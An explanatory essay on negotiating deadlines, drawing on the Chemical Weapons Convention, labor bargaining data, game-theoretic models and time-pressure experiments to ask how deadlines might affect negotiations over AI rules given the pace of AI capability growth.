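# Deadlines in negotiating rules for artificial intelligence

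## What a negotiating deadline is, and why the date matters for AI

A negotiating deadline is a date by which negotiators are supposed to reach agreement. For unions and employers, it may be the day a contract runs out, and for diplomats, the last day of a conference. Governments and legislatures working on rules for artificial intelligence (AI) also set deadlines, usually hoping that a fixed date will produce a deal where open-ended talks would drift. Sometimes it does, but whether negotiators reach a deal and whether the deal is any good both depend heavily on features of the deadline other than the date.

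Galbraith (2015), in *Deadlines as Behavior in Diplomacy and International Law*, found plenty of research by psychologists and economists on how individuals handle deadlines, but almost none on deadlines in international legal practice. Galbraith, a law professor, worked mainly from one case, the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty whose members agree to give up chemical weapons and destroy any they have. The Convention sets many deadlines, and governments met some and badly missed others.

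### The parts of a deadline

A deadline's effect depends not only on the date but also on who set it, what happens if it passes without agreement (the default outcome), who loses under that outcome, and who can extend it. Two dates from the Convention's history differ on almost all of these points.

Talks on chemical disarmament began in the late 1960s and went on for about two decades with hardly any emphasis on finishing. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would call for a target date, and the negotiators gave themselves one final year. This was a soft deadline, one that the parties can miss or extend with little consequence. If the negotiators had missed it, the talks would have continued and no government would have lost anything definite. They could also have given themselves another year. The final text nevertheless reached the United Nations General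 Assembly in September 1992, and Galbraith credits the target with speeding up the talks. The Soviet Union also collapsed in those months, so the target was probably not the only reason.

The second date concerned ratification. The treaty would enter into force 180 days after the sixty-fifth country ratified it, which turned out to be April 29, 1997. The US Senate had not yet approved the treaty. This time, if the Senate did not act, it would start without the United States, and no American could postpone the date, because it followed from other countries' ratifications. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told senators that the country would then lose its seat on the treaty's Executive Council for at least a year and its part in inspections, and that its chemical industry would face trade restrictions. The Senate consented by 74 votes to 26 on April 24. Fourteen countries, including the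 United States, ratified in the final week.

That deadline was softer than it looked. A deadline is hard when missing it brings a real loss that the negotiators cannot easily cancel. As Galbraith points out, only the council seat depended on timing, and even there the true cut-off probably fell a week or so later. The other losses would have come from staying outside the treaty, whatever the date. If the deadline did move the Senate, senators were acting on a partly wrong belief about what would happen if they missed it.

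Negotiators cannot always make a deadline hard by announcing that it is. Political Violence at Glance's *What The Iranian Nuclear Negotiations Tell Us About Soft Diplomatic Deadlines* gives two reasons from the talks over Iran's nuclear program. President Obama needed other countries to keep up sanctions, and they might have stopped if Washington had seemed to give up on diplomacy too early, so a threat to walk out on a given day was not very believable. A believable threat might also have backfired by convincing Iran that the United States meant to punish it regardless, leaving it no reason to concede anything.

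### Other dates that people call deadlines

In ordinary speech "deadline" covers several quite different dates, and a good deal of confusion about AI rules comes from running them together.

| Kind of date | What happens on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for agreeing | Negotiators are supposed to have a deal | The one-year target in the chemical weapons talks |
| Start date | Rules already adopted begin to bind | April 29, 1997, for the Chemical Weapons Convention |
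| Deadline for carrying out a duty | A party must have finished what it promised | Destruction of chemical stockpiles within ten years |
| Expiry date | A rule or commitment lapses unless the parties renew it | New START, the 2010 US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, ran for ten years with one permitted extension of up to five |
| Review date | The parties must re-examine a rule, which stays in force whatever they conclude | The Convention's own scheduled reviews of how it is working |

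Deadlines also differ in their legal consequences. In *TIME'S UP*, Galbraith separates purely political deadlines, which include many of those in negotiations, from dates when a legal opportunity closes, such as the last day to sign a treaty, and dates after which an obligation has been broken. A government usually breaks no law by missing a date for reaching agreement, but it does if it misses a date for carrying out a duty.

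The United States and Russia both did the latter. Members had to finish destroying their chemical weapons within ten years of the Convention's entry into force, by April 2007, and could obtain extensions of up to five years, to April 2012. American officials had pressed for these dates, and one of them, Donald Mahley, later recalled that the dates had seemed to offer "a very safe margin". The margin proved too small because environmental problems, opposition from people living near the destruction sites and shortages of money slowed the work. The United States knew long before 2012 that it would be late, and chose to break the rule openly instead of speeding up or asking the other members to amend the treaty.

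Russia finished on September 27, 2017, when the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, announced the destruction of all 39,967 metric tons that Russia had held (OPCW, 2017). Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called this "ahead of schedule", according to DW's *Russia destroys last Cold War-era chemical weapons* (2017), although the treaty's final deadline had passed more than five years earlier. The United States destroyed its last declared munition on July 7, 2023, in Kentucky, more than eleven years late. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that all stockpiles declared by members had then been destroyed. The United States did meet a newer commitment to finish by September 30, 2023, according to HDIAC, a US Defense Department information center.

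Galbraith reads the American overrun as a plain case of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. That seems right for the original dates, but it fits the later years less well, because by 2005 the delay was at least partly calculated. Mahley told the Senate that year that missing the deadline would not fatally damage American influence so long as the work visibly continued.

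The missed dates still had some use. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after chemical attacks there, and accepted a series of deadlines only months apart. It missed several, and it appears to have kept using chlorine as a weapon. But by late August 2014, 94 percent of its declared stockpile had been destroyed, and Galbraith thinks the tight early deadlines helped by drawing attention to each delay. The Convention's general timetable, by contrast, left most of the work to the end. For the most dangerous category of weapons, it required states to destroy only 1 percent within three years and 45 percent within seven.

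### Faster and better

"Faster" has a simple meaning: the parties settle on an earlier date. "Better" has several, and they need not go together.

The crudest measure of a deadline's effect is whether the parties reach an agreement. If a deadline turns some failed talks into deals, that counts in its favor, at least where the deals are better than what would happen without them. A second measure is how much value the parties get between them. Suppose one country cares mostly about inspections and another about technical help. A deal that gives each what it cares about leaves both better off than one that splits every issue down the middle, but finding it takes time. A third measure is how precise and binding the text is. A promise to destroy all stockpiles within ten years is more precise and binding than a promise to "work towards" disarmament, but negotiators short of time can get a signature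 by making the words vaguer.

The remaining measures apply after the signing ceremony. Most of the Convention's signatories signed in 1993, but it bound nobody until 1997. Some treaties never enter into force, and those that do may not last. In *Time to agree*, a study of peace negotiations, Pinfari (2010) observed that mediators increasingly use deadlines to unblock talks while paying little attention to whether the resulting agreements survive.

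By these standards the Convention did very well but took a very long time. It is in force, binds 193 countries, and has unusually strong provisions for checking compliance. One treaty cannot show whether the absence of early deadlines contributed to this success. Galbraith suggests that it may have helped the negotiators to be inventive, but regards the evidence as unclear because capable negotiators may simply have made sensible use of the extra years.

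### The pace of AI

AI is changing quickly, whereas chemical weapons changed little while diplomats discussed them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour, and they estimated that horizons were doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

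The measure is easy to misread. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, roughly

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h the chance is one half. So a 27-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for 27 hours; models usually finish much sooner than people do. Nor does it mean that the model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, and that the human times are closer to those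 of a new hire than of someone who knows the project.

The growth rate looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. A blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also change if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested. Doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Current models are already well past the easier range.

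A more serious doubt is whether these results carry over to ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's newest tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's series with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure was also growing much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, negotiators have more time than the 3.6-month figure suggests, but still less than the chemical weapons negotiators had. Nearly six years passed between Bush's call for a target date and the treaty's entry into force, and the negotiations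 before that had moved more slowly. Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014.

One worry is that rules will come too late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. The term means, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modeling errors, and Naam's figures count against this forecast. But rules could come too late whether or not such AI arrives in 2027, because a later treaty cannot undo some steps. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can collect all the copies.

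The opposite worry is that negotiators will set rules before anyone understands what they are regulating. The Convention's destruction dates were wrong by more than a decade, even though the weapons were old and familiar and the officials were confident. With AI, even the tests become outdated. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and by November it was using new ones. A rule that tied legal duties to the old tests would have needed rewriting within months.

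How much weight each worry deserves depends largely on how easily the parties can change an agreement. If they can amend it quickly, an early mistake is easy to fix and there is a good case for an early date. The United States decided to break the Convention's timetable without seeking an amendment, which suggests that governments do not always find amendment quick or worth the trouble. Waiting, however, may not bring better understanding. Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, so negotiators who wait could end up understanding them less well.

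## Why agreements come at the last moment

Negotiators who have months to reach an agreement often reach it in the last few hours before the deadline. Economists call this the deadline effect. It appears in wage talks, lawsuits and laboratory games, and it is probably the best-established fact about negotiating deadlines. Its causes are less settled, and they affect whether deadlines are useful. A deadline might produce deals that the parties would otherwise never have made, but it might also delay deals that they could have made weeks earlier.

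The classic demonstration is *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988), which reports a series of experiments in which pairs of anonymous players at separate computers had to divide a fixed number of lottery tickets. A player's share of the tickets was his or her chance of winning a cash prize. If the pair did not agree within roughly ten minutes, neither player got anything. A large proportion of the agreements came in the final seconds. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth later reviewed such experiments in *Bargaining under a deadline* (2003) and noted that this concentration near the end is far more robust than other features of the outcome, since the terms of a deal vary with the details of the game much more than its timing does.

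The effect may be exaggerated in the laboratory, because the tickets were worth as much in the tenth minute as in the first, so players lost nothing by waiting until just before the deadline. Negotiators outside the laboratory usually lose something by delaying, so the better test is whether their agreements still cluster near the deadline.

### Wage talks, lawsuits and basketball

The largest body of evidence comes from American labor contracts. *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992) covers 5,002 negotiations between 1970 and 1989, each involving at least 1,000 workers. Excluding contracts that the parties renegotiated and put into effect early, only 12 percent settled before the deadline, the day the old contract expired. Of the rest, 15 percent settled that day, and 24 percent of those still open settled the day after. These two days account for about 31 percent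 of all the negotiations (15 percent of the remaining 88, then 24 percent of the remaining 75). The daily settlement rate then fell to around 4 percent and, within a week, to about 2 percent.

Agreements spiked sharply at the deadline, but in 57 percent of cases the parties ran past it and took a median of 37 more days to settle. They did so because an expired contract did not force anybody to stop work. American law let employees carry on under the old terms while the talks continued, an arrangement that Cramton and Tracy call a holdout. Holdouts made up 47 percent of all negotiations and strikes only 10 percent.

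The expiry date of a labor contract is an unusual deadline because the union decides how firm it is. In Cramton and Tracy's model, the union strikes if the wage under the old contract has become low enough. Otherwise it holds out, because the old wage is still good enough to keep working for while it bargains. Their data fit this reasonably well. Strikes became more common when unemployment declined or real wages fell, while the share of negotiations that ran late varied much less from year to year. The same expiry date could therefore be a firmer deadline for a union bargaining after a burst of inflation than for one that was not.

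Lawsuits have a harder deadline, because a court decides the case if the parties do not settle. Gneezy and colleagues cite a study by Williams (1983) of civil cases in Arizona, in which 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of the trial. The difference between this 70 percent and the 31 percent for labor contracts is not enough to show that harder deadlines work better, because the first figure covers 30 days and the second covers two. The size of a measured deadline effect depends heavily on how many days around the deadline the researcher counts. None of these figures shows how many of the same disputes would have settled, or when, without a deadline.

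Professional basketball, which *Bargaining with a Deadline* (Nong and Huang, 2026) also uses as evidence, shows that two dates in the same industry can have very different effects. The owners of National Basketball Association (NBA) teams locked out their players at midnight on June 30, 1998. Six months of talks followed, while the two sides lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The owners then announced that they would cancel the rest of the season unless there was a deal by January 7, 1999. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Famous Negotiations Cases*, this date was largely arbitrary, yet it resolved the dispute. The earlier losses had grown a little each week, but with cancellation both sides would have lost all the remaining games at once. By January, each side had also had six months to learn how much the other was willing to endure, so the deadline may not have been the only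 reason they settled.

The WNBA, the women's league, had a more flexible deadline. Its labor agreement was due to expire on October 31, 2025, but the league and the players' union extended it to November 30 and then, just before the 11:59 p.m. expiry, to January 9, as Field Level Media's *WNBA, players union extend CBA to new Jan. 9 deadline* (2025) reported. In a sense this was a deadline effect too, although the two sides agreed only to more time. They were still far from agreement when January 9 passed. The players had already authorized their union to call a strike, but Field Level Media's *WNBA, players won’t extend CBA deadline; ‘status quo’ period expected* (2026) did not describe one as imminent. The two sides reached a new agreement later in 2026. The law journal article *WNBA’s Historic CBA* (2026) treats it as a correction of existing pay inequalities, with disputes over revenue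 sharing likely to return.

### A model of the last offer

*Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* (Fuchs and Skrzypacz, 2013) models how the bunching of agreements at a deadline depends on what the parties lose by missing it. A seller owns something that is worth nothing to her and v to a buyer, and only the buyer knows v. The seller makes all the offers but cannot commit to a price, so the buyer always has some reason to wait for a lower one.

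If the date passes with no deal, the seller gets αv and the buyer gets βv, so a fraction 1 − α − β of v is lost. The deadline is hardest when α = β = 0, because both sides then lose everything. When α + β = 1, missing the date destroys nothing.

Consider the seller's last offer. She faces one buyer but does not know which kind, so she has to think about every valuation the buyer might still have. Suppose these are spread evenly from 0 to k. She names a price p. A buyer who accepts gets v − p, and a buyer who refuses gets βv, so the buyer accepts if

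v − p ≥ βv, or v ≥ p / (1 − β)

Call this cutoff c. Then the price is p = (1 − β)c. The chance that the buyer's valuation lies above the cutoff is (k − c)/k, and in that case the seller receives p. Otherwise, with chance c/k, the buyer refuses and the seller gets α times a valuation that averages c/2. Her expected payoff is therefore

[(1 − β)c(k − c) + αc²/2] / k

A higher cutoff means a higher price but fewer buyers who accept it. To find the best balance, take the derivative with respect to c and set it to zero:

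(1 − β)(k − 2c) + αc = 0

which gives

c = (1 − β)k / (2(1 − β) − α)

The share of remaining buyers who settle at the deadline is 1 − c/k, which simplifies to

(1 − α − β) / (2(1 − β) − α)

The numerator is exactly the fraction of value that missing the date destroys. If that fraction is zero, nobody settles at the last moment.

| Share each side keeps if the date passes (α = β) | Value destroyed in a pair that misses the date | Remaining buyers who settle at the deadline | Value destroyed across all remaining pairs |
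|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third column shows why soft deadlines produce so little bunching of agreements just before the date. When the parties expect to resume talks the next morning with nothing lost, the last offer before the deadline is no different from any other. But the number of last-moment settlements does not rise in proportion to the loss. Destroying a fifth of the value produces half as many as destroying all of it.

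The same arithmetic applies to a deadline that the parties doubt. Suppose both sides think there is an 80 percent chance that the date will be extended with no loss of value, after which they would split the value evenly, and a 20 percent chance that the talks will collapse for good. Each side then expects to keep 0.4 of the value if the date passes, and a quarter of the remaining buyers still settle. So a deadline can have some effect without being fully credible. This may help explain why the target date in the chemical weapons talks seems to have sped up the negotiators even though they could have moved it. But each extension presumably makes the parties think another is more likely, which weakens the next deadline.

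The last column of the table shows a drawback of hard deadlines. With α = β = 0, half the remaining pairs settle and the other half lose everything, although each of them could have gained from a deal. The pairs that fail to settle account for only a quarter of the total value because their buyers have the lowest valuations. Moving from a 20 percent loss to a total loss doubles the number of last-moment deals but more than doubles the value destroyed. A hard deadline can therefore produce more agreements and still leave the parties worse off. This comparison does not show that soft deadlines are better overall, because it starts at the final moment and leaves out losses from continued delay, which a soft deadline may prolong.

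Who bears the loss also matters. Suppose missing the date destroys 20 percent of the value and the buyer keeps the rest (α = 0, β = 0.8). Half the remaining buyers settle, the same share as if missing the date destroyed all the value. If the seller keeps the rest instead (α = 0.8, β = 0), only one in six settles, because a seller who does well without a deal risks little by demanding a high price. A deadline therefore puts little pressure on the talks if the side making the final offer is comfortable with the default outcome.

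Before the last moment, the seller lowers her price gradually. Buyers with the highest valuations accept first because they lose the most by waiting. How many accept early depends on how much delay reduces a deal's value. In the example with α = β = 0, if waiting from the start of the talks until the deadline reduces that value by about 5 percent, about a tenth of buyers settle early and the rest are still negotiating when the seller makes her last offer.

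People demand less in a last offer than a purely self-interested negotiator would. In theory, making the last offer is an advantage because a negotiator who can wait until no time remains for a reply can turn any proposal into an ultimatum (Ma and Manove, 1993, *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*). Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 96 people, mostly students in Boston. A proposer had 25 tokens to share with a responder and could raise the offer after each refusal, but could never lower it. If the proposer gave up, both got nothing.

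With no deadline, two players who cared only about money should end with the responder taking 24 tokens, because the proposer would always do better to add one more token than to walk away. With a deadline, the theory predicts the reverse, because the proposer can wait until the final second and offer a single token. In the experiment, responders accepted an average of 13.3 tokens with no deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute deadline and 10.5 with a one-minute deadline. The deadline therefore shifted the terms toward the proposer, but much less than the theory predicts. It also made agreement somewhat less likely. The paper's totals imply that 87 percent of pairs agreed without a deadline, 80 percent with three minutes and 78 percent with one. Other experiments that vary the time allowed, such as Karagözoğlu and Kocher's *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (2019), also find more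 failures when time is short.

### Optimism, secret deadlines and stubbornness

Fuchs and Skrzypacz's explanation depends on one side not knowing what a deal is worth to the other. The model in *Durable Bargaining Power and Stochastic Deadlines* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2009) does not rely on this assumption. Both parties know what is at stake and agree on how strong each of them is today, but they disagree about how strong each will be later because each is optimistic about its own future strength.

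Take two parties dividing a dollar, each of whom expects to be in a position to claim 60 cents when the deadline comes. Their expectations add up to $1.20, so no division of one dollar can satisfy both of them now. In general, if S is the sum of what the two expect to get by waiting and δ is the fraction of value that survives the wait, they cannot agree when

δS > 1

With S = 1.2, the two sides would settle early only if waiting destroyed at least a sixth of the value. Once the deadline is close, their relative strength has little time to change, so both can see roughly where they stand. Their disagreement mostly disappears and they settle, usually on terms that disappoint at least one of them. There is a small probability that they misjudge it and miss the deadline.

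Simsek and Yildiz apply the same reasoning to elections. Two parties in a legislature that both expect to win seats will put off a bill until after the vote, even if they could legally pass it sooner. The election settles who has power for the next few years, so optimistic parties wait for it even though it is not a deadline for agreeing.

If optimism is the main cause, setting a firm date to stop talks from dragging on may prolong them. Simsek and Yildiz point this out and suggest making the date less certain, so that the parties have no particular moment to wait for. They also suggest putting the date in a period when bargaining power is changing quickly, so that a party's position on the day reveals less about its position afterward. An uncertain date would be awkward in practice, because governments set a public date largely so that ministers and officials can organize their work around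 it.

In both of these models the parties know about the same deadline. Negotiators also have private deadlines. A minister may need a deal before leaving office, or a company may be due to run out of money in the spring. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999), written with automated negotiating software in mind, studies what rational agents should do if each has a firm deadline that the other cannot see. It finds that both sides wait until the earlier deadline arrives, and the side that has it then concedes everything.

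An offer can reveal how much time the proposer has left. Suppose one side proposes an even split. The other side can infer that the proposer is probably short of time, since a side with months to spare would have kept waiting, so it should refuse and wait for more. If it accepts at once, the proposer learns that its offer was too generous. Neither side can therefore make a moderate offer without hurting itself, and the two never agree on a real division. In most cases, patience and willingness to take risks don't affect the result, which depends only on whose deadline comes first.

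People do agree on moderate divisions, including in Gneezy and colleagues' experiment, so the model cannot literally describe how humans bargain. Human negotiators care about fairness, and few private deadlines are completely secret or firm. But a weaker version of the point seems sound. A negotiator with a hidden early deadline has a reason to keep quiet about it, and to others that silence looks the same as having nothing to concede.

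Fanning (2016), in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, attributes the delay to reputation instead. Some negotiators will never reduce their demands. A flexible negotiator can gain by imitating them, since an opponent who believes the act may concede first. Conceding early would end the pretense, so both sides hold out until they are in serious danger of running out of time. In this account, the parties rush to settle before the deadline even though they do not know exactly when it will arrive. This result is in tension with Simsek and Yildiz's advice, because an uncertain date may weaken the effect of optimism but give stubborn negotiators more room for brinkmanship.

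These explanations can all be true at once, and we cannot separate them using the field data. The labor contracts fit the first explanation fairly well, since strikes were rare, holdouts were common, and most negotiations missed their dates. But unions chose between striking and holding out, and whatever led a union to strike may also have affected how quickly it settled. The 12 percent that settled early could equally be the firms with the most to gain or the pairs with the most realistic expectations.

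### More than two parties, and more than one issue

In all of these models, two parties divide one thing. International talks on AI can involve well over a hundred governments, and many of the bodies that hold such talks use a consensus rule, which lets any one participant block a decision. This makes it much harder for everyone to be ready by a given day. If each of 20 governments had a 95 percent chance of being ready to sign, and these chances were independent, all 20 would be ready only 36 percent of the time. Governments do influence one another, so the true figure could be a good deal higher, or lower if one refusal encourages others. Under a consensus rule, a deadline also creates only as much pressure to agree as it puts on the participant who would lose least by missing it. A government that prefers having no rules can let the date pass, however much everyone else would suffer.

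Negotiators often also have to persuade the people at home who must approve an agreement. Cramton and Tracy discuss an older theory of strikes in which the obstacle lies between union leaders and their own members. A leader who accepts a modest contract while members still expect a large raise risks being accused of selling out, and may prefer a strike that lowers their expectations. Cramton and Tracy set this conflict aside because a model with two parties is easier to work with. But it could matter a great deal for diplomats and legislators, who may find an early deal hard to defend at home even when its terms are good. A late-night settlement at least suggests that they held out for as long as they could. The negotiators' deadline may also differ from the deadline for those who must approve the result, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

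Finally, Fuchs and Skrzypacz's model leaves out the many issues in a real agreement. The seller can change only the price, so the pair either trades by the deadline or does not. Lawmakers can meet a deadline by dropping the disputed articles, writing them more vaguely or leaving them for later. They can also move other dates, as European Union lawmakers did in their 2026 deal to postpone parts of the EU's AI Act. Each of these counts as an agreement in a measurement of the deadline effect, whether or not the parties resolved their disagreements.

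## What laboratory experiments show about time pressure

To study deadlines in a laboratory, researchers give similar people the same task, allow some of them less time, and compare the results. This is close to rerunning a negotiation with a different deadline, which nobody can do with a real wage negotiation. The participants are usually students playing for small sums, but if the time limits are assigned at random, any large difference between the groups probably comes from the deadline. Researchers still disagree about whether time pressure, meaning too little time for the difficulty of the task, makes agreement more or less likely.

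### Ten minutes or ninety seconds

Karagözoğlu and Kocher ran the clearest experiment in which a short deadline caused talks to fail. In 2014 and 2015 they recruited 360 students at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each student negotiated once, by computer, with an anonymous partner.

Each pair played two department heads who had to divide a salary budget. Both took a 50-question general knowledge quiz and learned which of them had scored higher. They also learned that the company had once split a budget of 21,000 points by giving the better performer 14,000 and the other 7,000. The new budget was either 15,000 or 27,000 points, decided by the roll of a die, and the two had to agree on how to split it. They could exchange as many proposals as they liked, with a message attached to each. If time ran out before they agreed, neither got any of the budget.

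This gave each side a reasonable argument. The quiz winner could point to the old two-to-one split, and the loser could reply that an equal split was fairer because the quiz had not affected the size of the budget. On average, winners first asked for 69 percent of the budget, and losers first offered them 50 percent.

| Time allowed | Pairs | Pairs that failed to agree | Winner's average share when they agreed |
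|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89 | 4 (4.5%) | 59% |
| 90 seconds | 70 | 22 (31.4%) | 60% |
| 45 seconds | 21 | 8 (38.1%) | 62% |

A pair that failed to agree lost its whole budget, so cutting the time from ten minutes to 90 seconds cost these students about 27 percent of the money on offer. The 45-second group was too small to add much evidence. If it had failed at the same rate as the 90-second group, only one or two more pairs would have agreed.

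The students with 90 seconds did have time to bargain, making an average of 5.2 proposals per pair, compared with 11.5 in the ten-minute group. In both groups, the opening demands added up to a little under 120 percent of the budget, and the students who reached a deal made concessions of about the same size. But more of the 90-second pairs ran out of time before they had closed the gap between their demands.

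Time pressure seems to have done most harm to pairs that began far apart. Karagözoğlu and Kocher estimated the chance of failure with a standard statistical model, one version of which gives

chance of failure = Φ(−1.63 − 0.16g + s(0.56 + 3.34g))

Here g is the amount by which the two opening demands together exceed the budget, as a fraction of the budget. If both sides ask for two thirds of the budget, g is one third. The variable s is 1 for pairs with 90 seconds and 0 for pairs with ten minutes. The function Φ uses the bell curve to turn the total into a probability.

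| Excess of opening demands over the budget | Chance of failure with 10 minutes | Chance of failure with 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% |
| 17% | 5% | 30% |
| 33% | 5% | 50% |

How far apart a pair began mattered a great deal when they had 90 seconds, but hardly at all when they had ten minutes. The exact percentages are not very reliable because only four of the ten-minute pairs failed to agree, and Karagözoğlu and Kocher describe the evidence for this pattern as not fully conclusive.

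The short deadline did speed people up. Of the 70 pairs given only 90 seconds, 48 reached agreement, whereas at most 11 of the 89 pairs given ten minutes had agreed by the 90-second mark. Most pairs could therefore settle several times faster than they would have chosen to, but a large minority could not settle at all. Whether a short deadline is worth the extra failures depends on how much harm delay does. Here delay did no harm, because students who finished early had to stay until the session ended, so they gained nothing to offset the extra failures.

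The deadline also had a small effect on terms. Equal splits were rarer under time pressure, and Karagözoğlu and Kocher suggest that hurried negotiators may lean toward any available precedent. If so, a rushed agreement on AI would probably favor the side whose existing rules serve as the draft. But the evidence is thin, because the old two-to-one split did not become reliably more common and the winner's average share barely changed.

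### Why other experiments find more agreement

Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*. They statistically pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found that negotiators under high time pressure conceded more, cooperated more and were more likely to agree. Time pressure had a stronger effect on how people negotiated when the deadline was near and when the talks were simple. The effect was weaker when the opponent was inflexible and bargained hard. Cooperation rose less when negotiators had incentives to perform well.

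These conditions explain part of the conflict. Karagözoğlu and Kocher's students were playing for real money, and each had a principled reason to reject the other's idea of a fair split, so many of them probably faced an inflexible opponent. Karagözoğlu and Kocher point out that participants in many of the older experiments had little at stake. Such people can easily give way as the deadline approaches. The pooled result therefore seems a poor guide to talks on AI rules, which are complex and in which negotiators can lose a lot by giving way.

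The rest may be a matter of arithmetic. Suppose two parties begin a distance D apart and close the gap at a rate of r per minute. They agree within T minutes only if

rT ≥ D

A shorter deadline reduces T, but it may also raise r, and the effect on agreement depends on which changes more. Karagözoğlu and Kocher's averages imply that pairs with ten minutes made about 1.7 proposals per minute of bargaining, and pairs with 90 seconds about 3.8. If proposals are a fair guide to pace, the hurried pairs worked more than twice as fast but had less than a sixth of the time. If the deadline had been cut only from ten minutes to seven, working 43 percent faster would have made up for the lost time. So even if time pressure makes people concede faster in every experiment, it can produce more deals in some and fewer in others.

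Extra time can also do harm. In *Concession Bargaining* (Alberti, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), 288 participants worked in pairs to divide 650 points. If a pair failed to agree, one player got 175 points and the other 25. Each player stated a demand, and if the demands totalled more than 650, at least one player had to lower theirs by at least 25 points or the game ended in failure. Some games allowed three attempts and others five.

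Pairs agreed in 91 percent of the games with three attempts but only 81 percent of those with five. Eighteen percent of the longer games failed because both players refused to concede, compared with 4 percent of the shorter ones. Hardly any of the longer games failed because the players ran out of attempts. Players with five attempts also lowered their demands more slowly when they did concede, probably because each hoped that the other would go first. However, players conceded too much and left some points unclaimed in 41 percent of the shorter games, compared with 27 percent of the longer ones. Players with three attempts still earned more overall, about 91 percent of the available points compared with about 85 percent for players with five, according to a rough calculation from the averages.

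Alberti and colleagues attribute the difference from Karagözoğlu and Kocher's findings partly to the rule that ended a game when neither side conceded, and partly to the ten-minute limit, which was already long. They defend the rule as realistic for well-prepared talks between nations. That is doubtful, since the chemical weapons negotiators kept meeting for two decades and made little progress for most of that time. They also limited the number of attempts rather than the minutes, so their players did not necessarily have less time to think. Still, their result has some support from an experiment by Harinck and De Dreu (2004), cited by Karagözoğlu and Kocher, in which early impasses were sometimes more common under low time pressure than under high. Agreement may be most likely with an intermediate deadline, long enough for the parties to close the gap between them but not so long that both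 can wait without conceding. Nobody has yet shown how long that is, and it presumably differs from one negotiation to another.

Practice also matters. In *Bargaining under time pressure in an experimental ultimatum game*, Sutter, Kocher and Strauss (2003) used a game in which one player offers a split and the other accepts or refuses it. If the offer is refused, both get nothing. Players refused offers significantly more often when they had to answer quickly. Karagözoğlu and Kocher give the refusal rates as about 60 percent under time pressure and 20 percent with plenty of time. The difference disappeared when people played the game repeatedly. The Bilkent students negotiated only once, so some of their failures may have been beginners' mistakes, as Karagözoğlu and Kocher themselves suggest.

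### The value of the deal

In most of these experiments the parties divide a fixed sum, so time pressure can destroy value only by preventing a deal or by making people careless with the total. Real agreements can also create value through trades between issues, for example when one government cares mostly about inspections and another about technical help. If each values its own priority at 80 points and the other issue at 20, a halfway compromise on both gives each side 50 points, while a trade gives each 80. Psychologists call such a deal integrative, and the parties have to learn each other's priorities to find it.

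Karagözoğlu and Kocher cite an experiment by Carnevale and Lawler (1986) as evidence that time pressure can prevent agreement. In that experiment, time pressure hurt the parties' joint results when negotiators pursued their own gain, but not when they set out to cooperate. This suggests that governments that already want the same rules for AI may lose little by hurrying, while rivals who are each looking for an advantage could miss a deal that would have suited both.

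De Dreu (2003), in *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation*, suggested that haste might do this because people under time pressure are less motivated to process information carefully, so they fall back on rules of thumb when deciding what to demand. A negotiator who assumes that the other side wants the opposite on every issue will not look for the trade in the example above.

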